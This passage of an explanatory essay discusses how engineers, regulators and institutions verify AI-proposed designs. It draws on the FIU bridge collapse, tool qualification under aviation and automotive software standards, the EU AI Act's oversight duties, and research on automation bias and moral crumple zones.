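| The reviewer certifies the final plans | Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed letters saying that independent review had verified them |

The engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money this would take. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract to remove that work. So the engineer apparently knew that the review had left out the connections, but anyone reading the certificate would have assumed it was complete. The NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause, after FIGG's calculation errors.

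The fault also showed during construction. The connection cracked on 24 February, when workers removed the temporary supports, and the damage got much worse after they moved the span into place. Some cracks eventually grew to more than 40 times the width engineers usually accept. Everyone involved knew about them, including FIGG, the builder, the university and the state.

FIGG decided to retighten steel rods inside a diagonal member that met the deck at about 32 degrees. At that angle, tightening the rods pushes the connection sideways

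1 / tan 32° ≈ 1.6

times as hard as it clamps it down. The span fell just after the crew had retightened the rods. FIGG regarded the work as restoring an earlier condition, not as changing the design, so it did not get an independent review. The NTSB concluded that it was a design change and should have had both a review and a seal. A team that builds from AI proposals could easily make the same mistake if a model suggests a quick fix partway through the work, after the formal review is over.

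The signature on this bridge could not make up for the missing work. But this one case doesn't show that independent checks usually fail, especially since investigators don't study the bridges that reviewers saved. The NTSB thought that a qualified reviewer who checked the forces at every connection might have prevented the collapse, and it recommended requiring such checks.

### Verify the output or qualify the tool

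Standards for aircraft and car software depend less on a signature, because they cover the tools engineers use as well as the engineers. A development team can either verify what a tool produces or show that the tool is trustworthy enough that its output doesn't need verifying.

The aircraft standard, DO-178C, requires "tool qualification" when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify the tool. Tools that write flight code usually have to meet stricter requirements than tools that only check it, because a checking tool can miss a fault but can't introduce one. If a fault in the flight code could cause a catastrophe, the team has to qualify the tool that writes it at the strictest of five levels, which takes roughly as much rigour as developing the flight code.

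The car standard, ISO 26262, uses a similar method. The team assesses whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or miss one, and how confident it is that the development process would prevent or catch that error.

| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that the team would prevent or catch it | Does the tool need qualification? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | No |
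| Yes | High | No |
| Yes | Medium | Yes |
| Yes | Low | Yes, at the most demanding level |

A language model that writes part of a car's braking software could introduce an error. If the team reviews and tests the code as thoroughly as it would a person's, it can argue that it would probably catch the error, so it needn't qualify the model. But it has to qualify the model if it wants to skip some of that checking because the model is usually right.

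Qualifying an AI code generator would be very hard. With a conventional code generator, engineers can state what output it should produce for each kind of input, then test whether it does. Nobody can write a comparable specification for turning any English description into correct braking code. ISO 26262 also accepts earlier successful use as evidence, but mainly for the same version of the tool doing a similar job. AI companies replace their models often, and even one version can give different answers to the same request.

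The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. A team needs to qualify an AI reviewer if its approval replaces a required human review, but not if people also review the code in full, because then the team isn't relying on the AI. A small conventional program that checks one precise property is much easier to qualify, so a language model could write the code and the qualified program could check that property.

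Verifying the output is therefore the realistic option for now, but it works only if it is done well. A team might claim high confidence because a person reads every change, even if that person is tired and approves most of them without comment. The team could test its claim by planting known faults and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must also help these people "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

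As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 14 won't apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028.

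Even then, the duty probably won't cover most AI systems that design products. An AI system counts as high-risk in this area if it is a regulated product, or a "safety component" of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component is, or is meant to be, part of the product. The July regulation later revised the definition, but the new one still refers to "a component of a product".

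The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* lists an AI system that controls a lift's doors as a safety component, because a malfunction could injure someone. An AI system that proposed the design of the lift's brakes would seem to fall outside that definition, because it would not be part of the lift. Yet a faulty brake could do far more harm than a faulty door. The manufacturer would still have to show that the finished lift is safe, so the law, like the software standards, would rely on checking the output.

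Some design systems could still qualify as products themselves. The software that proposes radiation treatment plans for cancer patients would probably be a medical device under EU law, so Article 14 could apply to it. All organisations that use AI already have a weaker duty, to support their staff's "AI literacy". The July regulation clarified that they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

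Where Article 14 does apply, it may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes. A provider can change the display and write a warning, but it can't shorten a hospital's shifts or reduce an engineer's queue. Laux and Ruschemeier think that organisation should share the duty, and that both should have to use measures that work. They worry that providers will otherwise just tell people the bias exists.

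A court would also struggle to establish automation bias because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, one bad decision is rarely enough evidence. Suppose careful reviewers miss 40% of a certain kind of fault, and reviewers who defer to the AI miss 80%. One missed fault then only doubles the odds that an engineer was deferring (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). Four misses out of four would multiply the odds by 2⁴, or 16, but few engineers will leave such a clear record. The court also has to know what the right decision was, which is often easier for a broken bracket than for a hiring decision, where people can disagree about what is fair.

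Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and look for signs such as approvals only seconds apart. They also warn that providers might encourage people to reject too much, since the Act mentions automation bias but not under-reliance.

### Whether answerable people check more

These rules would be more useful if being answerable made people more careful. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996). Students and commercial pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids that sometimes failed. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

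But in their fuller 1998 report on the pilots, Mosier and colleagues wrote that deliberately making some of them accountable had no significant effect. The difference appeared only between pilots who said they felt accountable and those who did not. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case assigning responsibility to a careless pilot wouldn't change much. The study was small, though, and all the pilots already had a professional duty of care, so the extra pressure may have added little, as it might for licensed engineers.

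A later experiment with students gives stronger evidence that accountability itself can help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer automation-related errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that what people have to answer for matters. An employer who holds engineers responsible for safe designs but judges them on how many they approve may not get more careful checking.

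Neither experiment involved engineers or language models, and the participants could check the automation against other instruments in front of them. An engineer may have to do more work to get the evidence they need, such as drilling into a wall. Accountability might motivate them to do that work, but it doesn't give them the equipment, the time, or the knowledge to recognise a fault they have never heard of.

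Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing signals that supported their decisions but had not been there. An engineer who sincerely says they checked a design may be wrong too, so the records that North Carolina requires are better evidence than the engineer's memory.

### Blame without control

People can also be answerable for something they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

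One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had acted on misleading information from a display they had not designed.

The two builders in the Norwegian hackathon experienced a very mild version of this when they were embarrassed by ideas they had agreed not to reject. A developer who has to approve 50 AI-written changes a day faces a more serious one. If one of those changes deletes customers' data, the developer will be on record as having approved it, though the record may not show who set the quota.

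Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make this worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them. He also argued that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets the agencies and companies responsible for those algorithms shift the blame to the people who use them.

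Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms for decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Such decisions are harder to check than many designs, because a judge can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, while an engineer can load a bracket until it breaks. His criticism applies less to an engineer who has a good test and the time to run it than to one whose only evidence is the AI's own explanation.

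His solution is to make institutions justify their oversight before they rely on it. An agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that its plan for human oversight works in practice, then submit both arguments to public review. A company could similarly test its oversight by planting faults in designs and checking how many its engineers catch at their normal workload. If they caught only a few, the company would know before relying on an engineer's signature that it was poor evidence of safety.

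There is also an economic reason not to put all the responsibility on one person. Suppose one AI-proposed design in 100 has a serious fault, and an extra hour of checking raises a reviewer's chance of catching it from 60% to 70%. If missing the fault would cost the reviewer $50,000 in lost earnings, the hour is worth

0.01 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $50

to the reviewer. If the AI improves until only one design in 1,000 has such a fault, the hour is worth just $5. But if the fault would do $5 million of damage, that same hour is still worth $500 to everyone else. These numbers are invented, and most engineers care about more than their earnings. Still, a person can lose only so much, so the threat of punishment gives too little reason to check when failures are rare and very costly.

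Making the company liable as well narrows this gap, because a company usually has more to lose. It also gives the people who control budgets and deadlines a reason to care how much checking gets done. In Florida, those people might have asked, before anyone signed the certificates, how Louis Berger could do the same review for $61,000 instead of $110,000.
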